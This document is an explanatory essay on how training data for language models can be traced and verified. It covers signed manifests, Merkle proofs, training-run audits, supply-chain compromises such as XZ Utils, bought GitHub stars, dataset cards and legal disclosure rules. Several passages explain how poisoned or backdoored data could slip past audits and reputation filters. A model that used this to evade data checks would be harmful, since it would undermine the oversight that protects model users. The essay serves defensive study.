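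Signing has come to models before datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model during upload to Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, using the uploader's account identity. Users can then distinguish a model uploaded from Meta's account from an impostor's. The case study suggests dataset hubs could do the same. A "signed" label on a dataset would show which account uploaded it, but not how the account's owner collected the text.

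When Google announced the first stable version of its signing library, built with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, it named datasets as a later extension. In the conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025), Maruseac, who leads the project, proposes putting datasets in the same manifest as models and combining these records in a searchable database. If somebody then discovered poison in a medical dataset, users of the database could find every model trained on it, perhaps before anyone used those models. *Sentry* (2025) already does part of this by authenticating datasets as well as models and storing the hashes in Sigstore's attestation format.

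Google publicly advises signing every model, but it does not claim in its announcement to sign its own training data. When developers publish accounts of their data pipelines, they mostly describe filtering, such as JoyAI-LLM Flash's blocklist. A signed manifest would let outsiders check some of a developer's claims about where its data came from.

### A Merkle tree for four documents

A manifest that lists every hash is unwieldy for a corpus as large as Olmo 3's, and the clinic would have to download all of it to check one article. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the hashes together in pairs until only one is left.

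Take a corpus of four documents: the burns article d₁, a bus timetable d₂, a recipe d₃ and a news report d₄. The maintainer first hashes each of them:

h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

Then the maintainer joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and does the same with the two results:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The maintainer signs and publishes the root, which is 32 bytes long. Suppose the clinic has the extracted text of its article and wants to check that the corpus contains exactly that text. The maintainer sends two hashes, h₂ and h₃₄. The clinic computes h₁ from the text, combines it with h₂ to get h₁₂, and combines that with h₃₄. If the result equals the signed root, the article is in the corpus unchanged. If somebody had changed "20 minutes" to "2 minutes" before the maintainer built the tree, the result would not match the signed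 root.

The clinic never sees the other three documents. The proof also stays short as the corpus grows, because doubling the number of documents adds only one hash. A proof for Olmo 3's main mix would contain 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built such a tree for a small collection of traffic recordings. Each recording's entry covers its identifier and label as well as the sound, so changing a label from "truck" to "car" changes the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if it doesn't match. In a text corpus, the entry could cover the web address, the date of the crawl and the hash of the original page, which would stop anyone from attaching the clinic's address to another text without detection.

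Showing that a document is absent takes an extra step. If the maintainer sorts the entries by hash, they can show that the two entries on either side of where the document's hash would fall are neighbours, with nothing between them. This only rules out an exact copy, so a copy with one comma moved could still be in the corpus.

### Evidence of what the crawler saw

A signed root fixes what is in the dataset, but a dishonest crawler could have made up the pages before anyone built the tree. Signed web archives like those Webrecorder specifies reduce this risk a little, because the timestamp stops an archiver from inventing a page today and claiming to have saved it two years ago. A developer could also compare archives from several independent crawlers. If three hold the same version of the burns article from the same week, a forger would have had to corrupt all three or the clinic's own site.

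A notarised web session gives stronger evidence. The crawler holds only part of the HTTPS session's shared key, and a second party, the notary, holds the rest. They carry out the encryption together, so the crawler can't fake a reply on its own. The notary then signs a record of the session. Unlike the TLS-N extension, this works with the clinic's existing website. Anyone relying on the record still has to trust that the notary didn't conspire with the crawler.

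The joint calculation is much slower than an ordinary connection, and Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl averaged nearly 1,800 pages a second. Notarising every page looks unrealistic for now, but a crawler could notarise a random sample, or pages from the few thousand medical and legal sites where a forgery would do the most harm.

### Proving which data trained a model

A developer could sign a clean dataset and then train on different data. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes hash-based records to expose this substitution, and notes that the records guarantee only that the stated data went into training.

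*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a fuller method for language models. Repeating the entire training run would take as much computation as the original, so the developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor checks these for signs that the developer's account of the training is false.

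One safeguard stops the developer from finding a second dataset that would explain the same model. The developer has to compute the random seed for training from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here r is a short random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document changes both, so a false dataset would produce a document order that doesn't match the checkpoints.

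The auditor can check whether the order fits because, as Choi and colleagues discovered, a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. Each checkpoint should therefore do best on the batch of documents that came immediately before it. The auditor can test this on 1 per cent of the documents, and rerun a few suspicious stretches of training to see if they produce the same weights.

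The team trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) on about 8.8 billion tokens, and examined public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Excluding retraining, the new tests took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as training. They detected invented checkpoints and joins between two different training runs, and could reveal when a developer had skipped even a small part of the stated data.

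Secret additions are much harder to find, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test for. Retraining exposes them only if the auditor repeats the right stretch of training. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors. A few hundred documents are enough for a backdoor, so the method can miss the most dangerous data poisoning. The developer must also show the auditor its data and model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which much of the data is generated during training.

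#### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that lets anyone check a statement about secret data without seeing the data. In principle, a developer could prove every step of a training run this way. But training is substantially harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because it is long, each step depends on the one before, and much of it is random. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an older image network. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) therefore recommends starting with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that changes only a small add-on.

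*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) tries to avoid the computation needed to prove training by not proving the training itself. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of an approved dataset. The developer fine-tunes a model, calculates how much each layer's weights have changed, and combines those changes with numbers derived from the signature. The proof shows that the developer did this arithmetic correctly. The paper reports proof times between about one second and two minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions.

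Namazi and colleagues say this shows that the model must have learned from the approved dataset, but their equations don't seem to support that claim. A developer with a genuine signature for the hospital's dataset could train on other data and do the same arithmetic with the resulting weights, and the proof would not reveal it. Their formal definition of cheating also covers only a forged signature. ZKPROV ties a model to a signed description, which is useful as a public commitment, but it doesn't establish what the model was trained on.

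#### Recording the training run as it happens

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, came closer to a practical check. Their software runs alongside training and adds a signed entry to a chain for every weight update. Each entry contains a hash of the documents in that batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. At random moments, the software repeats an update to check that the stated documents produce the recorded result. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the method increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

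They found that repeating 1 per cent of the updates was enough to detect, almost every time, undeclared data in the amounts that poisoning attacks are known to need. The arithmetic behind this is straightforward. If undeclared documents affect k updates, the chance that the software repeats none of them is

0.99ᵏ

A dishonest developer has about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection if the extra documents affect 300 updates, and a 99 per cent chance if they affect only one. The attacks in the main test were spread evenly across the run, so the developer might do better by putting all the extra documents in one large batch, although a single update may not be enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

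The method also depends on a program that runs on the developer's machines and holds the signing keys. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code and assume that the developer can't imitate or alter it. They could replace this assumption with a zero-knowledge proof, but that would take much more computation. Two billion parameters is small for a language model, and it is not yet known how the method performs on the largest ones.

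Liang and colleagues proved a weaker claim about larger models. The developer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses some text and asks for a proof of how well the model predicts it. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof doesn't show which data trained the model, but an auditor could choose the burns article and treat an unusually good score as a hint that the model had memorised it.

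All these methods are meant to catch a developer who lies about the data. An honest developer would declare a poisoner's page along with the rest, so these methods would not detect it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* therefore uses both kinds of evidence, with provenance records to establish which datasets a developer may use and proofs to show which batches it did use.

### Valid attestations on malicious software

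Software developers have used attestations long enough to see how they fail. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Every malicious version carried a valid attestation. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI developer Mistral.

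The attackers published signed packages without forging anything. According to SLSA, the project behind the standard, they submitted a proposed change to TanStack's code, and an automatic check ran the change with more privileges than it should have had. Their code planted altered files in a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse to save time. When TanStack's genuine release job loaded the cache, the hidden code took the job's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. The attestations correctly named the project, build service and release job.

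SLSA said that npm's attestations reach only its build level 2, in response to some reports that the packages had met level 3. At level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record, which stops an outsider from claiming that a package came from TanStack's code when it didn't. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that no build can plant files in another's cache or reach the signing secrets. A service that met those rules would have blocked this attack.

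This is a fair answer, but SLSA acknowledges that isolation has limits too. Even at level 3, an attestation shows that the service faithfully turned the source code into a package, but not that the code was what its owners intended. SLSA recommends further checks, some of them simple. Both jobs that published the malicious packages failed, so an alarm for packages released by failed jobs would have caught the problem within minutes. SLSA also favours independent rebuilding, where someone else builds the program from the same source on separate machines and compares the results.

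Data pipelines have the same weak points. Filtering billions of pages is expensive, so teams keep the output of each stage and reuse it, much as TanStack's jobs reused their cache. An intruder who altered a stored file of filtered text could poison every corpus built from it, and each corpus would still get an accurate attestation. As in level 3, one stage shouldn't be able to change another's stored output, and the code that processes the data shouldn't have access to the signing key. Another group could also rebuild the data independently by running the same filters on the same Common Crawl files and comparing Merkle roots, provided the software gives identical results each time. Rebuilding a random 1 per cent of the files would be enough to expose widespread tampering.

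Google's comparison between data and software does not hold for what happens before collection. Software maintainers can review each change before they accept it, and a newer part of SLSA records whether they did, but a web corpus draws on tens of millions of hosts and nobody reviews their pages before the crawler saves them. Signing the pipeline therefore protects documents only after they are collected, and the developer still has to decide which hosts to trust.

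## The case for judging a source by its reputation

A developer can learn something about a website even if nobody signs anything. Other sites link to it or ignore it, people share its pages, and security companies list it if it spreads malware. Similarly, GitHub, the main site for publishing code, shows how many users have starred each project and who has contributed to it. Corpus builders use these reputation signals because they already exist for much of the web and for most public code, authors don't have to do anything, and sorting sources by a number takes almost no effort.

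Reputation can also be evidence that someone other than the publisher has judged an article favorably. If a burns charity links to the clinic's article, someone who knows the subject has probably read it and thought it was sound. The clinic's signature shows only that the clinic approved its own article.

### Upvotes, links and blocklists

OpenAI relied on reputation when it built the corpus for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes training the model on millions of web pages. OpenAI needed about 40 gigabytes of good text, but according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, Common Crawl's quality was too unreliable and choosing pages by hand would have been expensive. OpenAI therefore collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, up to December 2017, in posts with a score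 of at least 3.

The score is roughly the number of upvotes minus downvotes, so it measures whether a few people thought a link was worth seeing, perhaps because it was funny. It is also very easy to fake. A post starts with its author's own upvote, so two extra accounts can raise it to a score of three if nobody votes against it. In 2017 hardly anyone had a reason to fake votes to influence training data, because OpenAI had not announced that votes would count. A developer who published the same rule today would invite manipulation.

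Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, use the idea from economics that a signal is informative only to the extent that it is hard to produce without the quality it is meant to indicate. Once anyone can produce it easily, sensible people stop relying on it.

Domain rank does somewhat better by this standard. It scores a website by how many other sites link to it and how well linked those sites are, so faking a high rank requires building a network of sites or buying an expired domain that still has its old links. A blocklist of malicious domains is easier to get around, since a new domain costs a few dollars.

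Corpus builders also judge domains by the share of their pages that are relevant. *OpenCoder* (2024), a paper on an openly documented family of code models, describes a search for web pages about programming. If a classifier labelled more than 10 per cent of a domain's pages as related to code, the developers treated the whole domain as a candidate and marked its useful sections by hand, such as the questions section of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Pages from these sections then became training examples for the classifier, even if it had missed them before. This method finds good material efficiently, but anybody can post a question on Stack Overflow, so a stranger's text benefits from the reputation of the whole site.

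### What a star filter does to a model

GitHub users star a repository, or project, to bookmark it or show appreciation. Some corpus builders, including Gao, Biderman and colleagues in *The Pile*, used stars to pick out good code. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps by training two models with 1.1 billion parameters each. One was trained on 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript, and the other only on files from that data whose repositories had at least five stars.

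The filter made the model worse in all three languages. One test removed a line from a working program and asked the model to restore it exactly:

| Language | Data, all files | Data, 5+ stars | Lines restored, all files | Lines restored, 5+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 42% | 37% |
| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 64% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 61% | 57% |

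In another test, the models had 100 attempts at writing each of a set of short programs. The share of programs they got right at least once fell by 3 to 6 percentage points.

The filter removed more than two thirds of the data, which could explain the result by itself. Each model trained on 118 billion tokens, counting repeats, so the one trained on filtered data probably went through each file more than four times. Ben Allal and colleagues argue that the gap opened early in training, before repetition could have mattered much, and conclude that the starred files were also less useful.

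The OpenCoder team repeated the comparison with two models of 1.5 billion parameters and the same five-star threshold. The model trained on unfiltered code again did better, although the model trained on filtered code was better at predicting its own training files. The team suggests that popular code may be of higher quality but is less varied, so it is easier to predict and a model learns less from it. In a plot of the two datasets, the starred files covered a narrower range, which supported this explanation.

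Both experiments used small models and measured programming ability. They didn't test whether a star filter keeps out malicious code, which matters more for provenance. Still, a developer would need good evidence of a security benefit before accepting a weaker model, and neither experiment provides any.

### Stars as a tie-breaker

Recent corpus builders seem to rely less on popularity. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes choosing its 283 billion tokens of code by file type and content, for example by dropping files that are mostly digits. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes a move towards open pipelines that filter, deduplicate, remove personal information and check licences. For web text, Olmo 3 uses reputation mainly in its blocklist.

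The OpenCoder team rejected GitHub stars as a filter but still uses them to choose which copy of a duplicated file to keep, preferring the one with the most stars and the latest change. Nearly 75 per cent of the files it collected were exact duplicates. The rule matters most for near-duplicates because, as with web pages, the choice determines which version the model learns from.

An attacker could copy a little-known library, add a security flaw, and cheaply buy enough stars to overtake the original. If the original has no stars, the attacker might not need any, because a recent change could be enough to put the copy ahead.

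Criminals already make copies like this for other purposes. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes a copy of Orchid's own project, found through Bing. The copy included the project's full history and listed Orchid as a contributor, but someone had added a link to an archive file. Every few hours, the attackers deleted and remade that change so the project always looked recently updated. freeCodeCamp's *protect github repos from malicious clones* describes the same trick, sometimes with a few stars added, as a way to appear above the original in search results. The attackers copied a contributor history that normally takes years of accepted work to build, without doing any of that work.

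### The market for GitHub stars

The most thorough study of bought stars is by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. They built a program called StarScout and ran it on public records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

- *Throwaway accounts.* An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
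- *Accounts acting in lockstep.* At least 50 accounts star at least ten of the same repositories, and each repository gets 25 or more of those stars within 30 days.

A merchant who promises fast delivery will find it hard to avoid both. But genuine newcomers can look like throwaway accounts, and fake accounts also star some legitimate projects to blend in. He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as part of a campaign only if suspicious stars made up more than 10 per cent of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's total.

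StarScout flagged 6 million stars and, after the stricter check, 18,617 repositories. The problem peaked in July 2024, when about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had fake-star campaigns. Most of the flagged repositories were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among those that seemed legitimate, AI projects were the largest group.

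He and colleagues could not prove that any particular star was fake, but they found good indirect evidence. By January 2025, 90 per cent of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample. StarScout also found 81 per cent of the repositories in a malware campaign that another team had documented.

Merchants charged between $0.10 and about $2 per star and often promised delivery within hours. One sold stars in batches of 20 at 12 cents per star, so passing the five-star filter would have cost $2.40. StarScout would have missed this purchase because it ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars. The purchase would also have gotten every file in the repository past the filter, and a repository can easily hold a few hundred.

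Engineers at the software company Dagster bought GitHub stars from two merchants in 2023, and the more expensive stars lasted longer, according to a blog post by Saxena. All 100 stars bought at €0.85 each were still there a month later. The cheaper merchant sold them 1,000 stars for $64, and a quarter of those disappeared.

Attackers with enough accounts don't have to buy stars. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company JFrog discovered in December 2026. The attackers prepared 1,557 GitHub accounts, which gave each other about 340,000 stars, or more than 200 per account. They put up their latest set of malicious repositories in 11 hours. One of their download pages displayed the file's checksum, a hash that showed only that visitors had received the attackers' file intact.

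Detecting fake stars can also hurt honest projects, because new users who join GitHub to star something exciting look a lot like a merchant's bots. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of popular AI agent software, flags a star if it meets at least two of three warning signs: a new account, an empty profile, and an hour in which the repository received 50 or more stars. AutoGPT had a burst of flagged stars that coincided with the popularity of its demonstration.

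#### Why people may be harder to fool than filters

Bought stars don't seem to persuade many programmers. Shen and Sood chose 100 new Python packages at random, asked acquaintances to star them all, and bought 50 extra stars for each of 25. Once the stars had been added, those 25 packages had a median of 69 more stars than the untreated ones. Over the following months, Shen and Sood detected no effect on downloads or on contributions to the code. Another study, by He and colleagues, found a small and temporary benefit. A 1 per cent increase in fake stars was associated with about 0.07 per cent more real stars the next month, but the association became negative after two months.

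This is reassuring about people, who can read the documentation or look at the code before installing a package. Shen and Sood warn that AI agents that choose packages with little human oversight may check less carefully. An automatic corpus filter is even easier to fool, because it checks only whether a count reaches five.

### Two years of honest work on XZ Utils

Some attackers earn a good reputation by doing useful work. XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools, and nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements to its lead maintainer, Lasse Collin. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several GitHub projects.

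In April 2022 another user, Jigar Kumar, began complaining about the slow pace of releases and pressuring Collin. Jia Tan was by then an obvious candidate to help. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first solo merge to December 2022. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) describes the rest of Jia Tan's rise in the project: reviewing other people's code, arguing for adding maintainers, dealing with the community, and moving the project to a GitHub organisation that Jia Tan had set up.

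Version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils came out on 24 February 2024 with malicious code hidden in its test files. Altered build scripts extracted the code and added it to the finished program. The code targeted sshd, which handles remote logins, and would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers without a password. Debian withdrew the compromised version on 28 March, almost five weeks after the first malicious release.

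Before the malicious code was discovered, account age, accepted patches and the project's standing would have counted in Jia Tan's favour. A signature would not have helped either, because Jia Tan had become a legitimate maintainer with the authority to approve releases. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends review by several people, provenance checks and public logs of every signature. Review seems the most useful of these, since a log would only have recorded a real maintainer's approval, but one attacker can pose as several people. In June 2023 an unknown contributor, Hans Jansen, submitted a feature that the malicious code later relied on. *Wolves in the Repository* accepts that the contribution may have been genuine, but notes that the account had done little else and contributed nothing after the discovery.

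A similarly patient attack would work on a training corpus. Someone could run a helpful medical website for three years, let hospitals link to it, and then change a few hundred pages shortly before a crawl. But the XZ attack took more than two years of skilled work, and supporters of reputation can fairly say that very few attackers would do that much work, while almost anyone could spend $2.40 on stars.

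### Bought, inherited and stolen accounts

An attacker can skip those years of work because reputation belongs to an account or a domain, and both can be transferred. GitHub accounts with history and achievements sell for up to $5,000, according to *how to ruin all of package management* (2025). The buyer gets the account's age, contributions and followers.

Stealing an account with a good reputation can take less work than building one. In the campaign that Antipov describes, the attackers also used 175 mostly old profiles on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, and had probably hijacked some of them. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to propose changes to 61,764 repositories in November 2026. Checking the age or history of the stolen accounts would not have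 revealed the theft, because real people had opened and used them.

Attackers can also use a famous name. Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* describes a malicious imitation of an OpenAI project that reached 244,000 downloads and briefly led the site's rankings. During that time, a developer who chose sources by popularity would have ranked it first.

Reputation is also of little use in judging an honest newcomer. More than 40 per cent of the files in the SantaCoder data came from repositories with no stars, and most of their authors had presumably done nothing wrong. A clinic that opened its website last month would also have no links, upvotes or history, however good its advice on burns.

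### Combining signals and waiting

Supporters of reputation can answer much of this by combining several signals and waiting for them to settle. He and colleagues found that 84 per cent of repositories with fake star campaigns were active for less than ten days. A corpus builder who accepted only repositories at least a year old would exclude nearly all of these and also benefit from GitHub's own clean-up.

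The accounts behind the stars are informative too. All the stars that Shen and Sood bought in May 2023 came from accounts created around 20 April that year. Shen and Sood suggest that GitHub show how old the accounts behind a project's stars are, how many have written a substantial amount of code, and how quickly the stars arrived. A filter that counted only stars from established programmers would have excluded all the stars they bought. Five accounts at the top price of $5,000 each would cost $25,000, roughly 10,000 times as much as the cheapest batch of stars.

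The real increase would be much smaller. Most old accounts surely sell for less than $5,000, and a merchant can reuse them for many customers. Many already do, judging by the lockstep accounts that He and colleagues found, which stayed active about as long as ordinary ones. The signals also aren't independent, because one bought or stolen account can meet the requirements for age, history and followers at once.

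Every extra requirement also excludes more honest newcomers, and the star experiments suggest that losing varied sources makes a model worse. Reputation is therefore probably more useful for deciding which sources to examine closely than which to delete. A new repository without stars could go through stricter checks, and so could an old one whose behaviour suddenly changed.

### Tying a reputation to a key

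Signatures would make such changes easier to notice, because a developer could record a publisher's history under its key instead of its web address. Someone who bought the clinic's expired domain would get the name and the incoming links but not the key, so they would start without a reputation. Similarly, someone who copies a signed software project can't sign the added change with the original author's key.

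Honest publishers would benefit too. The clinic could move to a new domain without losing its record, and an author who needed to stay anonymous could still build a reputation under a signing key.

How well this works depends on the kind of key. With Sigstore, a thief who takes over an account can sign as its owner. A long-lived key that the clinic stores away from its website would stay safe if a password were stolen, but the clinic would need a way to transfer its reputation if it lost the key. An owner can also sell a key along with a business. An attacker who earns trust before abusing it, as Jia Tan did, would have a key with an excellent record.

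A signing key lets a developer link a source's reputation across documents, but the developer still has to decide how much history is enough and what to do with sources that have none. Outsiders can judge those decisions only if the developer writes them down.

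## The case for documenting datasets with cards and disclosures

The people who assemble a dataset know where the text came from, what they deleted and which parts they never checked. Later users would like to know this too, but much of it is lost because nobody asks. Advocates of dataset cards think honest omissions like these cause more provenance failures than forgery does. If they are right, asking every dataset's creator a fixed set of questions would do more good than a signature, which can only protect information that someone has recorded.

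In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. The paper is mainly concerned with accidents. For example, three commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 33 per cent of the time on darker-skinned women, although nobody had attacked them. Developers can easily build on unsuitable data if its creators never described it.

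The questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" follow a dataset's life: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is good for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They want creators to read them all before collecting any data, because people who expect to explain a choice may choose differently. For the same reason, they don't want software to fill in the answers.

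Gebru and colleagues completed a datasheet for Pang and Lee's polarity dataset, one of their two worked examples. The dataset contains film reviews for training programs to tell praise from criticism. The datasheet names the creators, at Cornell University, and their funders. The reviews come from newsgroup posts, and version 2.0 has 2,000 of them, with no more than 40 by any one author. The most useful answers are probably the less flattering ones, that nobody tested whether the sample was representative and nobody told the reviewers that researchers would use their posts. Gebru and colleagues chose this dataset partly because its creators had documented it so well, so most datasheets would take more work.

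One standard question is whether the dataset relies on outside resources and whether anyone guarantees that those will stay the same. For the lists of image web addresses that Carlini and colleagues later attacked, a maintainer could only have answered that nobody guaranteed this. That answer would have warned everyone who downloaded the images, although it would not have stopped anyone from buying an expired domain. Another question is whether the creators kept the raw data. A developer who hopes to check publishers' signatures needs to know this because cleaning the data destroys the signatures.

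Later proposals go further. *Datasheets for Datasets* has few questions about security, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that company registries reject any training dataset without a datasheet.

### Cards that software can read

A developer who combines hundreds of datasets will not read a datasheet for each one, so several groups have turned parts of dataset cards into fields that a program can search and compare.

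MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released the Croissant format in 2024. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, creator and licence. It also gives the address and hash of the dataset's files and the layout of its records, so training software can load the data without custom code. An extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data.

A data bill of materials is a list of all the datasets used to build a model or a larger dataset. The idea comes from software companies, which keep similar lists so they can quickly find the products that contain a faulty component. The two main formats for those lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now also have fields for datasets.

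The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its provenance standards in 2024. They cover who issued the data, where and how it originated, and what consent and licence terms apply. These fields suit data that one business buys from another, but are much less suited to web text because a crawler can't supply consent records for the pages it collects.

All of these records are ordinary files, so their authors can sign them with a separate signature. CycloneDX also allows a signature inside the file. Signing is most useful for Croissant because it lists hashes, so one signature can cover both the description and the data. If a signed card contains no hashes, somebody can attach it to different data.

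### Tracing 1,858 datasets by hand

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence about honest omissions. A team of lawyers and machine learning researchers examined 44 popular fine-tuning collections, which together contain 1,858 text datasets. People had often repackaged these datasets several times, sometimes under a new licence.

For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence listed in the paper, on GitHub, on Hugging Face and on Papers with Code, a site that matched papers with their code and data. They then looked for a licence that the authors had given to the data itself, not the accompanying software. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required credit, or required adaptations to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest. Volunteers went through about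 500 academic papers to find out where the text originally came from, because later collections usually cite the paper and leave out its sources.

The three websites showed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. The annotators searched further and reduced this to about 30 per cent. So for most of the datasets with no licence shown, the authors had chosen one but nobody had copied it to the website.

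Mahari and colleagues also report that 66 per cent of the Hugging Face licences they analysed fell into a different category of permitted use from the authors' own. Their counts, which come to just under 65 per cent, combine several kinds of mismatch:

| Hugging Face entry compared with the annotators' finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Same category, or no licence in either place | 655 |
| No licence shown, although the authors had given one | 894 |
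| Licence shown, although the annotators found none from the authors | 175 |
| Licence shown, but in the wrong category | 134 |

Missing licences account for about three quarters of the mismatches, which fits the advocates' view that people mostly leave things out. But the entries that people did fill in were unreliable too. Hugging Face showed a licence for 569 datasets, and the annotators disagreed with 309 of them (54 per cent). The most harmful mistakes involve 122 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use although their authors had restricted them to non-commercial or academic use. Some of these may be arguable, because the team treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, and lawyers dispute whether those terms bind people who didn't generate the data.

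The team thinks contributors often mistook a code licence for a data licence. A signature would have preserved that mistake, but a form with separate boxes for code and data might have prevented it.

There were signs that licensing was improving. Roughly 50 to 80 per cent of datasets from before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12 per cent of those from 2023. However, fine-tuning datasets are small and have named authors, and nobody could trace the pages of a web corpus by hand in the same way.

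Mahari and colleagues built a tool that automatically writes a "Data Provenance Card" with links to each dataset's sources, creators and licences. Anyone who merges two datasets can join their cards. Gebru and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of automation, but the two approaches can work together. Software can copy a licence more reliably than a tired volunteer, while the dataset's creators write the parts that only they can explain, such as why they left something out.

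### Which cards people complete

Hugging Face suggests a set of sections for every dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed all 7,433 cards on the site and found that more popular datasets tended to have more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0 per cent of the cards had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent among datasets with no downloads. Good cards may attract users, or creators may put more work into cards for datasets that people use.

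A section of a card can be filled in and still omit important information. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined the content of 321 cards and found that more than half of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57 per cent of them. Only 18 per cent of the cards said who produced the source data. For text from the open web, this is often unknown, but saying so on the card would still be useful to a developer.

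### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open source. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

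The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the level of detail, which depends on where the data came from:

- *Public datasets.* Developers name each dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data they used of one type, such as text or images. They describe the others in general terms.
- *Their own crawling.* They name the crawler, give the dates, and list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
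- *Commercially licensed data.* They state only whether they have licensing agreements and for which types of data.
- *Synthetic data.* They name the models that generated it if those models are on the market, and describe any others.

The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, so developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of their training data, and they can give its total size as a broad range, such as more than 10 trillion tokens.

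The rule on domains has a large gap. The Commission treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that gets all its web pages there can name Common Crawl and list no domains. Even a developer with its own crawler would probably not have to list the clinic, whose website is far too small for the top tenth. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether the developer used a particular work.

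California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* requires only a "high-level summary" covering 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material.

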